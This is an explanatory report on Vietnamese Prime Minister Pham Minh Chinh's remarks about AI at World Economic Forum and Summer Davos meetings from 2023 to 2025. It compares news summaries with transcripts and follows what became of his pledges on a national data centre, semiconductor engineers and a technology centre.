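# Pham Minh Chinh's speeches on AI at the World Economic Forum and Summer Davos

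## When did Chinh speak at World Economic Forum meetings, and what records exist?

Pham Minh Chinh was Prime Minister of Vietnam from April 2021 until 7 April 2026, when the National Assembly elected Le Minh Hung to succeed him, according to *Politburo member Le Minh Hung elected as new Prime Minister* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster VOV. From June 2023 to June 2025, he spoke at five meetings of the World Economic Forum (WEF), a Swiss-based organisation that regularly brings together political and business leaders. He did not mention AI in his main public speech at the first meeting, but by the third he was naming it among the forces that would shape the world's future. He usually spoke through interpreters, and most accounts of his remarks come from Vietnamese state media, so the English wording of his quotations varies considerably between sources.

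The five meetings were of two kinds, the Davos annual meeting and Summer Davos. The annual meeting is the WEF's main event and takes place each January in Davos, Switzerland. Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) put attendance in January 2026 at close to 3,000 people from over 130 countries, including about 60 national leaders and almost 850 company heads. Summer Davos, officially the Annual Meeting of the New Champions, takes place in China and is smaller. The World Economic Forum (2025) expected just over 1,700 leaders at the 2025 meeting in Tianjin. For a Vietnamese prime minister, Summer Davos is also an occasion for diplomacy with China. Chinh went to Dalian in 2024 at the invitation of Chinese premier Li Qiang and WEF founder Klaus Schwab, and VOV World (2024) reported that he met President Xi Jinping on the same trip.

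### The sessions

Leaders give prepared addresses at the opening plenary, the formal session for the whole meeting. Chinh gave one in Dalian on 25 June 2024. A year later, he attended the plenary in Tianjin with five other heads of state and government, including the host, Li Qiang. *PM Pham Minh Chinh attends opening plenary of WEF Tianjin 2025* (2025), published by VietnamPlus, the website of the state-run Vietnam News Agency (VNA), mentions no speech by him there.

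In a public conversation, which Vietnamese reports call a policy dialogue, an interviewer questions one leader on stage for about half an hour. Thomas Friedman, the New York Times commentator, questioned Chinh at Davos in January 2024, with Schwab also taking part. VnEconomy (2024) counted the session as one of eight that the WEF organised with heads of state and government that year. Gillian Tett, editor-at-large of the Financial Times, questioned him there on 21 January 2025. That conversation was streamed live on the WEF's online platforms and was one of five such dialogues, according to VietnamPlus' *PM addresses special policy dialogue at WEF meeting in Davos*. Børge Brende, the WEF's president, questioned him in Tianjin on 25 June 2025. That session ended with questions from scholars and delegates, according to The World and Vietnam Report's *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh charts Vietnam’s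 path at WEF’s policy dialogue*.

Two of Chinh's panels concerned the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the regional bloc to which Vietnam belongs. VTV's *PM speaks at discussion on ASEAN at WEF Davos 2024* (2024) records that he shared the first, on 17 January 2024, with the Thai prime minister, Srettha Thavisin. Brende moderated the second, a year later, and The Star's *Malaysia to prioritise energy, connectivity and bloc's independence as Asean chair* (2025) lists the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, as the only other ASEAN head of government on the panel. The World Economic Forum's *Here’s how soft power can help Asia’s Century get back on track* (2025) places Chinh on another panel, in Tianjin on 25 June 2025, with Hong Kong's financial secretary and politicians from Indonesia and Sri Lanka.

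At a country strategic dialogue, the WEF gathers leaders of its member companies to hear one government set out its plans and investment policies. Vietnam Law Magazine's *PM addresses WEF's Country Strategic Dialogue on Vietnam* (2023) describes the one held in Tianjin on 26 June 2023, the only event of its kind at that meeting. Schwab, Brende and about 50 company leaders took part. Chinh spoke about institutional reform, skills and infrastructure, and asked the WEF and its members for help with technology, finance, training and modern governance. He had held a virtual dialogue in the same format with more than 60 business leaders in October 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Prime Minister of Viet Nam Speaks with Global CEOs on Strategic Priorities* (2021). Since the audience consists of possible investors, what a prime minister says about technology at these events is partly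 a sales pitch.

The table lists the main sessions at which he spoke.

| Meeting | Session | Moderator, host or fellow speaker | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, June 2023 | Country strategic dialogue, 26 June | Klaus Schwab and Børge Brende, WEF | News summary |
| Tianjin, June 2023 | Panel, "Braving the Headwinds", 27 June | Brende, moderator | WEF recording, machine transcript, news summaries |
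| Davos, January 2024 | Public conversation | Thomas Friedman, with Schwab | WEF recording, news summaries |
| Davos, January 2024 | Panel, "Learning from ASEAN", 17 January | Srettha Thavisin, fellow speaker | WEF recording, news summary |
| Dalian, June 2024 | Opening plenary, 25 June | Li Qiang and Schwab, present | Full English text |
| Dalian, June 2024 | Dialogue with chief executives, 26 June | Schwab, co-chair | Official summaries |
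| Davos, January 2025 | Country strategic dialogue, 21 January | WEF officials | News summary |
| Davos, January 2025 | Public conversation, 21 January | Gillian Tett | WEF recording, news summary |
| Davos, January 2025 | Seminar on trade, 21 January | Rebeca Grynspan, moderator | News summary |
| Davos, January 2025 | Panel on ASEAN | Brende, moderator | WEF article with quotations, press reports |
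| Tianjin, June 2025 | Policy dialogue, 25 June | Brende | News summary |
| Tianjin, June 2025 | Panel, "Is Asia's Century at Risk?", 25 June | Chery Kang, CNBC anchor | WEF article |

Grynspan heads UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Dai Bieu Nhan Dan's *PM addresses seminar on global trade, development in smart era in Davos* reports that the WEF designed her seminar exclusively for Vietnam, which then expected to host UNCTAD's next conference. The Dalian dialogue of 26 June, which Vietnam's Ministry of Industry and Trade (2024) describes, had an audience of chief executives, as a country strategic dialogue does. Chinh also chaired a discussion with innovative businesses in Dalian. The table leaves out a talk with investors in Davos on 17 January 2024 because a Vietnamese ministry, Vietnam's Geneva mission, a business network and the investment firm VinaCapital organised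 it on the sidelines, according to Viet Nam News' *Prime Minister promotes Việt Nam's potential as a leading trade destination* (2024).

Chinh was still in office in January 2026, but Deputy Prime Minister Bui Thanh Son led Vietnam's delegation to Davos that month (VOV, 2026). Donald Trump had also invited Vietnam to the signing of the charter of a Board of Peace for Gaza, which Son attended there on 22 January, according to the Embassy of Vietnam in Canberra. Chinh's own contact with the WEF had continued after the fifth meeting. On 26 November 2025, at a Vietnamese forum in Ho Chi Minh City, he spent more than an hour answering questions on science and technology from Stephan Mergenthaler, a WEF managing director (VnEconomy, *PM Pham Minh Chinh engages in dialogue with WEF Managing Director*, 2025).

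### The 2023 speech on six headwinds

Chinh gave his first public speech in person at a WEF meeting on 27 June 2023, in the opening session in Tianjin. Brende told the panel that world growth would slow to 2.8% that year, while he expected about 6% in Vietnam, and asked Chinh for his recipe for both Vietnam and the world. Brende then told the audience to put on their headsets, so the surviving English is an interpreter's. The transcript (World Economic Forum, 2023) was produced by speech-recognition software and carries a warning about errors. In one passage, Chinh proposes "to address and breathe the headwinds", where the interpreter must have said "brave".

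He named six headwinds: recession and inflation; the lasting damage from COVID-19, which he thought would take more than a few years to repair; geopolitical competition, with protectionism and the "decoupling" of economies; the war in Ukraine, because of its effect on food and energy supplies; developing countries' weaker resistance to outside shocks; and climate change, disasters and pandemics.

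He proposed mostly economic and diplomatic remedies: solidarity between countries, a recovery in production and jobs, preferential policies from bodies such as the World Bank, wider export markets and lower trade barriers. He also called for an end to wars and recalled that Vietnam had lived through more than three decades of war. He said the government was concentrating on infrastructure, institutions and worker training at home.

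Chinh did not mention AI in these remarks, and neither did any other speaker in the session. He did mention digital technology three times. He listed digital transformation with green growth and the circular economy (an economy that reuses its materials) as new drivers of growth, and he cited digitalisation as one reason to train workers. In his closing minute he said, through an interpreter, "digital transformation without electricity, without the Internet, we are going to fall behind". He treated digital technology as one of several sources of growth, and one that poorer countries could not use without basic infrastructure. He did not describe it as a danger or as something for governments to regulate.

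AI did come up that week, when Chinh met Schwab in private the day before the panel and discussed the agenda for Davos in January 2024. *Prime Minister meets WEF Executive Chairman in China* (Thuy Dung, 2023), an article on the Vietnamese government's news portal (VGP), reports that both men thought the Davos meeting should focus on applying AI and other new technologies in production, services, farming and skills training. The article does not make clear which of them raised the idea. On the same day, Vietnam and the WEF signed a memorandum for 2023 to 2026. One of its six areas of cooperation covered digital transformation and a centre for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a name for the spread of AI and related technologies through the economy.

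The WEF's programme was also changing. A year later, in Dalian, "entrepreneurship in the age of AI" was one of the meeting's six pillars, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the New Champions 2024* (2024). So part of the change between Chinh's first speech and his later ones probably reflects what the organisers asked guests to discuss.

### Transcripts, recordings and summaries

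Several accounts of the same few minutes of the 2023 panel survive, so readers can compare the sources. Even the WEF's own pages differ slightly. In the transcript, Chinh calls for "global solidarity and multilateralism", while *Top leaders discuss managing economic hurdles at AMNC23* (Di Caro, 2023), an article on the WEF's website, gives the phrase as "global solidarity and uphold multilateralism". These differences are small repairs to an interpreter's grammar and don't change the meaning.

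The Vietnamese summary departs further from the transcript. Viet Nam News' *PM highlights international solidarity to cope with headwinds at ongoing Summer Davos* (2023), which VNA's English service produced, puts "No country can address the global challenges alone" in quotation marks, where the transcript reads "No one country can solve the issues alone". Presumably a journalist translated the Vietnamese afresh. The summary also makes some of his remarks more specific. In the transcript, he asks for support for developing countries with capital, technology, training and better institutions. In the summary, he asks the WEF, its members and others to give Vietnam that support. His general call for favourable conditions for businesses becomes a pledge to keep improving Vietnam's business environment. The request for Vietnam is close to one Chinh had made to company leaders the day before, so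 the reporter may also have drawn on that session, or on a prepared text. Elsewhere the summary loses detail. It mentions digital transformation once and omits his closing remark about electricity and the internet. The absence of AI from a news summary of a closed session is therefore weak evidence that Chinh did not talk about it.

The World Economic Forum's *Braving the Headwinds* (2023) is a recording of the panel and runs nearly 59 minutes. The World Economic Forum's *A Conversation with Pham Minh Chinh, Prime Minister of Viet Nam* has the 2024 Davos session with Friedman, which lasts 31 minutes and 23 seconds, with simultaneous interpretation between English and Vietnamese. The World Economic Forum's *A Conversation with Pham Minh Chinh, Prime Minister of Viet Nam* (2025) has the Davos session with Tett, which lasts 31 minutes and 19 seconds. It offers separate English and Vietnamese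 audio, so a listener who knows both languages can check the interpretation. The World Economic Forum's *Learning from ASEAN* (2024) has the 2024 ASEAN panel and runs almost 45 minutes.

Meetings with company leaders are much harder to check. Information about them comes mostly from VNA, VGP and Vietnamese ministries, which generally paraphrase what was said. For instance, the account of the 2023 country strategic dialogue includes the companies' praise for Vietnam but no questions or complaints from them. Reports in several outlets may also come from a single source. VnEconomy and the friendship organisation VUFO (2024) describe the Friedman session in nearly the same sentences because both used VNA copy.

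A full official text of a speech is available for only one of the five meetings, Dalian. The World Economic Forum's *Address by Viet Nam Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh* (2024) presents it as a transcript, but it is more likely a prepared text in English. The version in VGP's *Full remarks by Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh* (2024), published online the same day, is almost identical. Both have "tittle" for "title" and a doubled "President" before Ho Chi Minh's name, and two people transcribing a speech by ear would be unlikely to make the same spelling mistake. The text is therefore good evidence of what the Vietnamese government wanted to say in English, but slightly weaker evidence of the words the audience heard.

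Both versions also have Chinh say that he is glad to "return for the third year" to the Annual Meeting of the New Champions, but Dalian was his second Summer Davos. The *Roundup* on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal describes the 2023 meeting as the first that the WEF had held in person since the pandemic, and Chinh's 2021 dialogue with the WEF was a separate virtual session. A Chinese specialist on Southeast Asia, interviewed in June 2024 for a VNA article that VUFO (2024) republished, spoke of two years in a row. VietnamPlus counted 2025 as the third consecutive invitation, and Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that Brende referred in June 2025 to dialogues over three consecutive years. Dalian was the third WEF meeting of any kind that Chinh had attended in person, after Tianjin and Davos, so a speechwriter or translator may have turned a third meeting into a third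 year.

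## What did he say Vietnam would do about AI, and what came of it?

Chinh first set out a plan for AI at the Davos annual meeting in January 2024, seven months after the Tianjin panel where he did not mention AI. He added to the plan at Davos a year later. His remarks on AI at both meetings are quoted here mostly from news summaries, so the English wording is the reporters'.

### Three audiences in one day

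On 16 January 2024, Chinh chaired a dialogue with international companies on AI, cars and semiconductors. The organisers were Vietnam's Ministry of Planning and Investment, its embassy in Switzerland and FPT, a large Vietnamese technology company, according to FPT's *Mr. Truong Gia Binh Expects to Make Vietnam a Hub* (2024). Google, Siemens, Qualcomm, Mahindra and the clothing company H&M sent delegates. Chinh brought the governor of the central bank and the ministers for planning, industry, science and education.

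*Viet Nam commits to developing semiconductor, AI, automobile industry* (Khanh Phuong, 2024), an article on VGP, gives the most detailed account of his requests to the foreign companies. It reports that he asked them to invest in research and development, master core technology and apply AI in Vietnam. He also asked them to support Vietnamese businesses in this work and to build training programmes with universities for engineers in AI and digital technology. In return, he promised favourable conditions for investment. FPT mentions "preferential policies" for the chip industry, but neither account gives a tax rate, a sum of money or a deadline.

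The accounts differ on whether Vietnam's national data centres already existed. Tiến Dũng's VnEconomy article *PM* (2024) reports Chinh as saying that Vietnam had issued an AI strategy and "built national data centers" to connect with those of ministries and localities. In FPT's version, the strategy involves establishing such centres. FPT's version is almost certainly more accurate, since the government approved the national data centre only in October 2023 and did not open it until 2025.

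The reports also differ on how the companies replied. Tiến Dũng writes that Google, Siemens, Qualcomm and Ericsson committed to expanding their business in Vietnam, while Khanh Phuong reports only a wish to cooperate. FPT quotes Scott Beaumont, Google's president for Asia-Pacific, who wanted to apply AI to health management, traffic and flood forecasting in Vietnam. None of these reports includes a company's figure for new investment, so "committed" is probably too strong.

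Chinh's best-known number from that day concerns chips, not AI. He told the companies that Vietnam would soon issue a project to train 50,000 semiconductor engineers. In his public conversation with Thomas Friedman the same day, he put the figure at 50,000 to 100,000, according to VietNamNet's *PM delivers keynote speech at policy dialogue on Vietnam’s global vision* (2024), which carries VNA's report. He may have spoken more loosely on stage. FPT's chairman, Truong Gia Binh, told the company dialogue that a training centre FPT had founded with the state's National Innovation Center and an American partner, TreSemi, would help to train 50,000 more semiconductor engineers.

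Chinh told Friedman that AI was a national priority, along with digital transformation, science and technology, and the green transition. According to VNA's summary, he called these "objective requirements and strategic choices". He said Vietnam would use AI's advantages and limit its negative effects, starting with a national database, better policies for attracting investment and more effective training. He also hoped companies would combine production, consumption, research and training, presumably so that Vietnam would get more from them than assembly work.

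He made a similar appeal at a country strategic dialogue that day, before about 60 leaders from the WEF's member groups. VietNamNet reports that he asked investors there to put more money into high technology, including semiconductors and AI.

### What he added in 2025

When Gillian Tett questioned Chinh on 21 January 2025, he cited Resolution 57 on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, which the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had just issued. According to VietnamPlus's summary of his answer, he said the resolution would strongly boost investment in research and development. Such resolutions set a direction, which the government and the National Assembly then turn into laws, budgets and projects.

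He also said that AI development in Vietnam must be based on Vietnamese data, and that the government was working to protect intellectual property so that foreign technology investors would have a fair legal framework. VietnamPlus reports "plans to complete the construction of a national data centre by June 2025", while VOV (2025) says only that the government "hopes to inaugurate" the centre by June.

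AI can't have taken up much of the half-hour. Tett also asked about relations with the United States and China, Vietnam's trade surplus, and climate change, and Chinh talked about rice farming and nuclear power.

Resolution 57 calls for making data a main "means of production", according to a passage that the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, quotes in Vietnamese. In Marxist economics, the term covers things such as land, machinery and raw materials, which a society needs to produce anything else. The same passage calls for rapidly developing large databases and a data industry.

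### How the parts fit together

Chinh usually grouped his policies under three "strategic breakthroughs": institutions, infrastructure and human resources. For AI, institutions mainly means laws that determine which agencies and companies may share data, and that give foreign investors some assurance that they will keep the rights to technology they bring into the country. Infrastructure includes the data centre, which is meant to combine records that ministries hold separately. Trained engineers turn the data into working systems, while foreign companies supply money, know-how and some of the teaching.

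Each part depends on the others. A data centre does little for AI developers if ministries do not share their records, or if the law does not allow outsiders to use them. Engineers may leave if no company does advanced work in Vietnam. FPT's chairman had a slightly different emphasis from Chinh on this last point. At the company dialogue, he argued that the way to attract young people to the chip industry was to create chances for them to work in the United States, Japan and South Korea.

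The engineer target is also only loosely related to the rest. Designing or packaging chips is a different job from building AI models, so a country can have many chip engineers but few AI developers. The summaries of the Davos sessions contain no target for the number of AI developers.

### What "Vietnamese data" could mean

Neither VietnamPlus nor VOV reports that Chinh explained the phrase to Tett. The phrase could refer to language, since a model trained on a large amount of Vietnamese writing and speech will generally make fewer mistakes in Vietnamese and answer questions about the country's laws, places and customs more accurately. It could also refer to official records. An AI service for hospitals or land registration needs accurate Vietnamese records, even if its model comes from abroad.

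On a stricter interpretation, companies would have to keep Vietnamese data inside the country, or the state would prefer models trained by Vietnamese organisations. The difference matters to the investors Chinh was addressing, because demand for better Vietnamese-language services would give foreign companies a market, but a preference for home-trained models could close part of it to them.

The two summaries also leave open whether the principle would apply to foreign products that Vietnamese people already use, and whether a foreign model would meet it after further training on Vietnamese text. Neither summary includes details from Chinh on who could use the state's data, what privacy rules would apply or where the computing power for training would come from.

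The most specific official guidance dates from August 2026, four months after he left office. The Ministry of Public Security's *National Data Center requested to master core technologies* (2026) describes the centre's plans to build Vietnamese-language datasets, datasets for particular sectors and "multimodal" datasets, which combine text with material such as images or sound. The ministry wants to use them to train and "gradually" master Vietnamese AI models. It treats data sovereignty, meaning a state's control over its own data, as the foundation of AI sovereignty. Its plan therefore includes the language, official records and a good deal of national control. The word "gradually" suggests that Vietnam will keep using foreign models in the meantime. The plan is good evidence of the government's current policy, but not proof of what Chinh had in mind 19 months earlier.

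### The national data centre

The data centre is the easiest of his pledges to check, because he gave it a date. The government had approved the project on 30 October 2023 in Resolution No. 175, according to VGP's *National Data Center No. 1 opens in Ha Noi* (2025). Under that resolution, the centre collects and combines data from state agencies, provides computing facilities to agencies that need them, and analyses the data to help the government make policy on matters such as insurance, healthcare and education.

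The Ministry of Public Security, which runs Vietnam's police, was in charge of building the National Data Center. It announced the founding of the center as an organisation on 25 February 2025, according to the ministry's *National Data Center Party Organization holds first Party Congress for 2025–2030 term* (2025). The building, National Data Centre No. 1, opened at the Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park in Hanoi on 18 August 2025, about seven weeks after the end of June, which was a short delay for a project that took nearly two years. The site covers more than 20 hectares and has 1,300 server racks, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam launches national data center in Hanoi, among SE Asia’s largest* (2025).

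At the opening of the national data centre, Chinh called it only an initial step, with Centres No. 2 and No. 3 to follow, and said it must boost the development of AI, "particularly Vietnamese AI", according to the summary in VietnamPlus' *National data centre embodies Vietnam's will, aspiration*. The products on show that day were mostly for administration. VGP counted 21 digital platforms and other products, including the public services portal, a system for sharing data between agencies and a marketplace for data. Chinh said the main result would be to save people and businesses time on official procedures.

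Vietnam has been slower to get useful data into the centre than to build it. On 12 January 2026, Chinh chaired the first meeting of a national steering committee on data. According to the State Bank's Vietnamese summary, he listed bottlenecks that were holding back both a data market and Vietnam's ability to develop AI independently. He asked officials how to make data accurate, complete and up to date at the source, and how to end the habit of treating it as a private fief. He also asked how to balance open data against privacy and national security, and how to price data. He was still asking these basic questions a year after telling Tett that AI must rest on Vietnamese data. In the same speech, he cited a forecast, from experts the summary does not name, that data combined with AI could bring in $80 billion by 2030.

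By August 2026 the centre had met several international standards for reliability, but the ministry said the data still had to be cleaned and standardised in the coming period. During a visit to the centre, Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung told ministries to finish their own databases, particularly the land database.

### Intellectual property and engineers

The pledge on intellectual property is harder to judge. VietnamPlus reports that Vietnam's new intellectual property law denies copyright and patents to works that AI creates entirely by itself, though a person who makes a substantial creative contribution, for example by supplying ideas or editing the result, can still qualify as an author or inventor. That settles a question about who owns AI output, but whether foreign companies' technology is safer in Vietnam than before depends mainly on how courts and officials enforce the law.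 Chinh's prediction that Resolution 57 would boost research investment included no figure or date, at least in the summaries, so it is hard to tell whether it has come true.

The government issued the engineer programme eight months after he announced it. Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 1017/QD-TTg 2024 Program on development of human resources* (2024), dated 21 September 2024 and signed by Deputy Prime Minister Le Thanh Long, sets a minimum of 50,000 people for 2030, the lower of the two figures from Davos. Hanoi Department of Foreign Affairs' *Vietnam develops skilled workforce for semiconductor training programs* (2024) breaks this down into at least 42,000 engineers, 7,500 people with master's degrees and 500 doctoral candidates. Of the 50,000, 15,000 are to work in chip design and 35,000 in production, packaging, testing and related jobs.

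AI has a small place in Vietnam's programme to develop a workforce for the semiconductor industry. The country aims to have at least 5,000 people with advanced AI skills serving the industry by 2030, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Human resources development program for semiconductor industry approved*. The programme also provides for training 1,300 lecturers.

Officials say that the training of 50,000 semiconductor engineers is on schedule. On 29 October 2026, Võ Xuân Hoài, deputy director of the National Innovation Center, called progress "khá khả quan" (fairly promising) in VnExpress' *Tiến độ đào tạo 50.000 kỹ sư bán dẫn 'khá khả quan'* (2026). He said that about 7,000 chip design engineers were working at companies in Vietnam and that the country could reach its numerical target. He was more cautious about quality, and wanted students to have more practical work and more contact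 with industry. His centre helps run the training, so his assessment is not independent.

Figures in the same article show how much the target depends on retraining. Universities began admitting students to specialised chip courses in 2024, and the courses take four or five years. Nguyễn Anh Tuấn, who directs a state centre for trial chip production, expected the first graduates between 2028 and 2030, at 2,000 to 3,000 a year. Three years of graduates would add 6,000 to 9,000 people to the 7,000 design engineers already at work, for a total of 13,000 to 16,000. That is close to the target for design but at least 34,000 short of the overall target of 50,000.

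Some of the rest may already have jobs in chip factories, and about 1,000 people a year receive scholarships for semiconductor training in Taiwan. Most would have to come from short courses for graduates in related fields, which Ho Chi Minh City, Da Nang and Dong Nai are helping to support. VnExpress does not report how many people have completed one. Without that figure, the claim that the programme is on track is hard to verify, and the result will depend partly on how much training officials require before they count someone as a semiconductor engineer.

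### The technology centre and the forum in Ho Chi Minh City

Chinh's cooperation with the WEF also led to the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which was planned in the 2023 memorandum and belongs to a WEF network that promotes new technologies. VietNamNet's *WEF helps to develop centre for industry 4.0* reports that in Davos on 16 January 2024, Ho Chi Minh City's chairman and Jeremy Jurgens, a WEF managing director, signed the document to establish the centre, with Chinh and Klaus Schwab present.

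Chinh opened Ho Chi Minh City's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution on 25 September 2024. It was the second such centre in Southeast Asia and the 19th in the world (Kim Loan, *Viet Nam launches Center for Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2024). The centre, a partnership between the city and large companies, is meant to recommend policies, help raise money, and help the government and businesses apply new technology (VietnamPlus, *PM launches HCM City Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2024). Experts at the city's economic forum that week thought it would need international partners and a better-trained local workforce to be useful (Viet Nam News, *How to make HCM City's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution effective*, 2024).

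In Tianjin in June 2025, Chinh asked the WEF's interim chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, for support to make the centre a leading model within the network. He also asked for the city's economic forum to become an annual "WEF Autumn Meeting", which would have put it beside Davos and Summer Davos. Brabeck-Letmathe promised to speed up work under the 2023 memorandum, with a focus on practical projects. The summary from Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) does not record an answer on the autumn meeting.

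The city held its Autumn Economic Forum that November in coordination with the WEF, and more than 500 businesses took part. Chinh spoke there for an hour with the WEF's Stephan Mergenthaler on 26 November. VnEconomy's English account of the conversation is an AI translation from Vietnamese, so its exact wording is unreliable. Chinh described science and technology as Vietnam's path to high-income status by 2045. Asked about the combined digital and green transition, he listed five kinds of measures: better institutions, infrastructure, databases, training and "smart governance".

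He also explained how he thought the three breakthroughs helped the economy: better institutions reduce the cost of complying with rules, modern infrastructure lowers companies' other costs and helps them join international supply chains, and training supplies the skilled workers that the transition requires. He said state money should attract private money, and that foreign capital and technology were important but domestic resources would be decisive. His tone had changed since January 2024, when he was asking an audience of foreign companies for help.

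VnEconomy's short article does not report Chinh mentioning AI by name. However, SGGP's *Vietnam advances its intelligent economy toward green, sustainable future* (2025) reports that Mergenthaler said in his opening speech to the forum that day that AI was already shaping productivity and business models.

The forum has continued since Chinh left office. The technology centre organised the next one, from 26 to 29 October 2026, and the two main days carried the WEF's name. The centre's director called this arrangement rare for the WEF, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Ho Chi Minh City to host Autumn Economic Forum late this month* (2026). Vietnam Investment Review's *Prime Minister attends Autumn Economic Forum 2026 in Ho Chi Minh City* (2026) reports that Chinh's successor, Le Minh Hung, attended the high-level plenary. His programme included a 60-minute dialogue with the WEF, much like Chinh's.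 On 28 October the city and the WEF announced a strategic partnership, according to Viet Nam News' *HCM City leader welcomes World Economic Forum managing director* (2026).

So Chinh has got part of what he asked for in Tianjin. The event is annual and the WEF takes part, but it still belongs to Ho Chi Minh City. In October 2026, the city's leaders were still suggesting that the WEF link it with Davos and Summer Davos, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Hô Chi Minh-Ville et le WEF renforcent leur partenariat stratégique* (2026).

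The technology centre's own progress is harder to establish because two reports, both from VNA, conflict. Le Courrier du Vietnam says the centre's first ten members received their certificates at the 2026 forum. Viet Nam News says they were the first ten members of the city's new international financial centre.

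## What did he say about AI's risks and international cooperation?

Chinh's most direct remark about AI's drawbacks at a WEF meeting came in January 2024, in an answer to Thomas Friedman. He spoke of using AI's advantages and "mitigating its negative aspects", starting with a national database, investment policy and training. The wording comes from VNA's summary, which VietNamNet published.

VNA's summary gives no example of a negative aspect, although he may have given one, so it is hard to tell what he wanted these measures to prevent. Training might help workers whose jobs AI changes. A more accurate national database might reduce mistakes in services that rely on it, although gathering personal records in one place also creates a privacy risk. Policies for attracting investment do not obviously reduce any harm. All three measures were already part of his plan for building an AI industry,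 and they fit his remarks about advantages much better than those about negative aspects.

### The Dalian speech

The address Chinh gave in Dalian on 25 June 2024 is easier to assess, because the World Economic Forum published a full English text. It mentions AI twice, first in a list of three factors on which Chinh said the world's future depends. One was the rapid advance of science, technology and innovation, "particularly in digitalization and artificial intelligence". Another was climate change, disasters, resource depletion and ageing populations, and the third was a world that wars and great-power competition were splitting apart. He did not say whether he considered AI a problem like the other two factors.

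He then named three areas that would drive growth: the digital economy, the green and circular economy, and a third that combined skilled workers, AI and the "fourth industrial revolution". He presented AI here as something to develop. He added that these areas would affect every person and sector and needed a new approach centred on people. He didn't explain what that approach would require of anyone who builds or uses AI.

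His requests for international cooperation concerned development. He wanted rich countries to help poorer ones improve their market institutions and governance, build infrastructure (including digital infrastructure), obtain advanced technology and train workers. He also called for closer cooperation on global policy, but there he discussed monetary policy, public spending, trade and investment, not rules for AI.

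Chinh also asked countries to unite in "not politicalizing and discriminating global science, technology, and innovation", according to the official text. He did not name a country or a measure, so it is unclear which restrictions he had in mind. The request suits Vietnam, which wants technology from several rival powers. Five months earlier he had asked Google and Qualcomm to invest in the country, and in Dalian he praised China as a leader in research and information technology. He made a similar appeal at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025, calling on members to avoid "the politicization of science and trade", according to a news summary by VOV World (2025).

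Sim's South China Morning Post report, *China plays ‘crucial role’ in global economy*, quotes Chinh as hoping for a strong Chinese economy "with fair competition and deep integration". The official text mentions integration but not fair competition. Chinh may have added the phrase, or an interpreter may have been working from a different draft. But a proposal for AI rules would have been a far bigger addition, so the text is still good evidence that he did not make one.

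### The intelligent age as a set of social goals

The WEF chose "the intelligent age", its name for an era shaped by AI and related technologies, as the theme of the Davos meeting in January 2025. Vietnamese reports often translate the phrase as the "smart era". Chinh gave his own account of this era twice in two days, first at the trade seminar moderated by the UN official Rebeca Grynspan and then at the ASEAN panel.

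At the seminar, he said that people must understand the smart era from four aspects. The English version in Dai Bieu Nhan Dan only names them, but *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh* (2025), an article in rather rough English from the provincial newspaper Báo Nghệ An, describes each one. The next day he set out six conditions for ASEAN's success in the smart era, which VietNamNet (2025) lists. The table shows the two news summaries side by side.

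| Area | UN trade seminar, 21 January | ASEAN session, 22 January |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and security | Peace and cooperation | Peace, with no conflict or war |
| Economy | Rapid and sustainable development | Rapid and sustainable growth |
| Environment | Sustainable use of resources | Responsible use of resources, for the sake of future generations |
| Society | Progress and social justice, with no one left behind | Equity and inclusion, with no one left behind |
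| Culture | Not listed | Unity in diversity, with each member keeping its own character |
| Relations with the world | Not listed | Closer integration and shared knowledge |

The ASEAN list is essentially the seminar list plus culture and foreign relations. The World Economic Forum's *Will ASEAN be the world's most attractive region in 2025?* (2025) quotes him as saying at the ASEAN session, presumably through an interpreter, that "it has to be an age without war". He then called for an age of peace and of "comprehensive, inclusive growth".

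These are goals for societies and governments. A standard for AI systems sets out what a developer or user should do, such as test a product before selling it, label computer-generated images, or let a person overrule an automated decision. A company can't check its software against a goal such as peace in Southeast Asia. Someone could derive rules for AI from Chinh's goals, though he doesn't do so in any of the accounts. For example, "no one left behind" might become a duty to make digital services available in poor districts, and an age without war might justify limits on autonomous weapons.

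VietNamNet reports that he spoke of the immense challenges of the smart era and called it an inevitable path, but it does not list the challenges. His praise for the digital economy framework agreement that ASEAN was then working on was probably the closest he came to discussing regulation. The World Economic Forum's article presents the agreement as an example of regional integration, with the aim of doubling ASEAN's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030.

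Anwar Ibrahim, the Malaysian prime minister, did talk about AI on the same panel. One of his priorities for the year was using it to improve connections within ASEAN. According to the WEF's article, he said the bloc's leaders tend to "formulate a policy that will benefit one another" in areas such as AI. These remarks are not a detailed position on risk either, but they show that speakers could raise AI policy in the session.

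### Two proposals for Asia

By the Tianjin meeting of June 2025, published accounts of Chinh's remarks barely mentioned AI. *Prime Minister shares Viet Nam's development path at WEF Tianjin Meeting* (Huong Giang, 2025), a VGP article on his 25 June policy dialogue with Børge Brende, does not mention it at all. Chinh talked about reaching high-income status by 2045, 8% growth in 2025, relations with China and the United States, and administrative reform.

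On the same day he spoke on the panel "Is Asia's Century at Risk?" and proposed five directions in which Asia should be a "pioneer", to use the word in VNA's summary:

1. Keep the region peaceful and stable, and protect the basic values of international relations.
2. Lead in science, technology, innovation, digitisation and the green transition.
3. Connect value chains (the steps that different companies and countries perform in making a product) and deepen economic integration.
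4. Encourage entrepreneurship and create an open, transparent business climate.
5. Strengthen cultural and social ties, with people at the centre of policy.

The World Economic Forum quotes Chinh, through an interpreter, as wanting Asia to move from "the factory of the world to a global hub for innovation and digitalization". He again presented technology as a way to move up in the world economy. But he also listed many risks to Asia for the panel, including protectionism, inflation, epidemics and ageing. The only one specifically about digital technology was cybersecurity, according to VietnamPlus' *PM proposes five pioneer orientations for Asia to secure prosperity, sustainability*.

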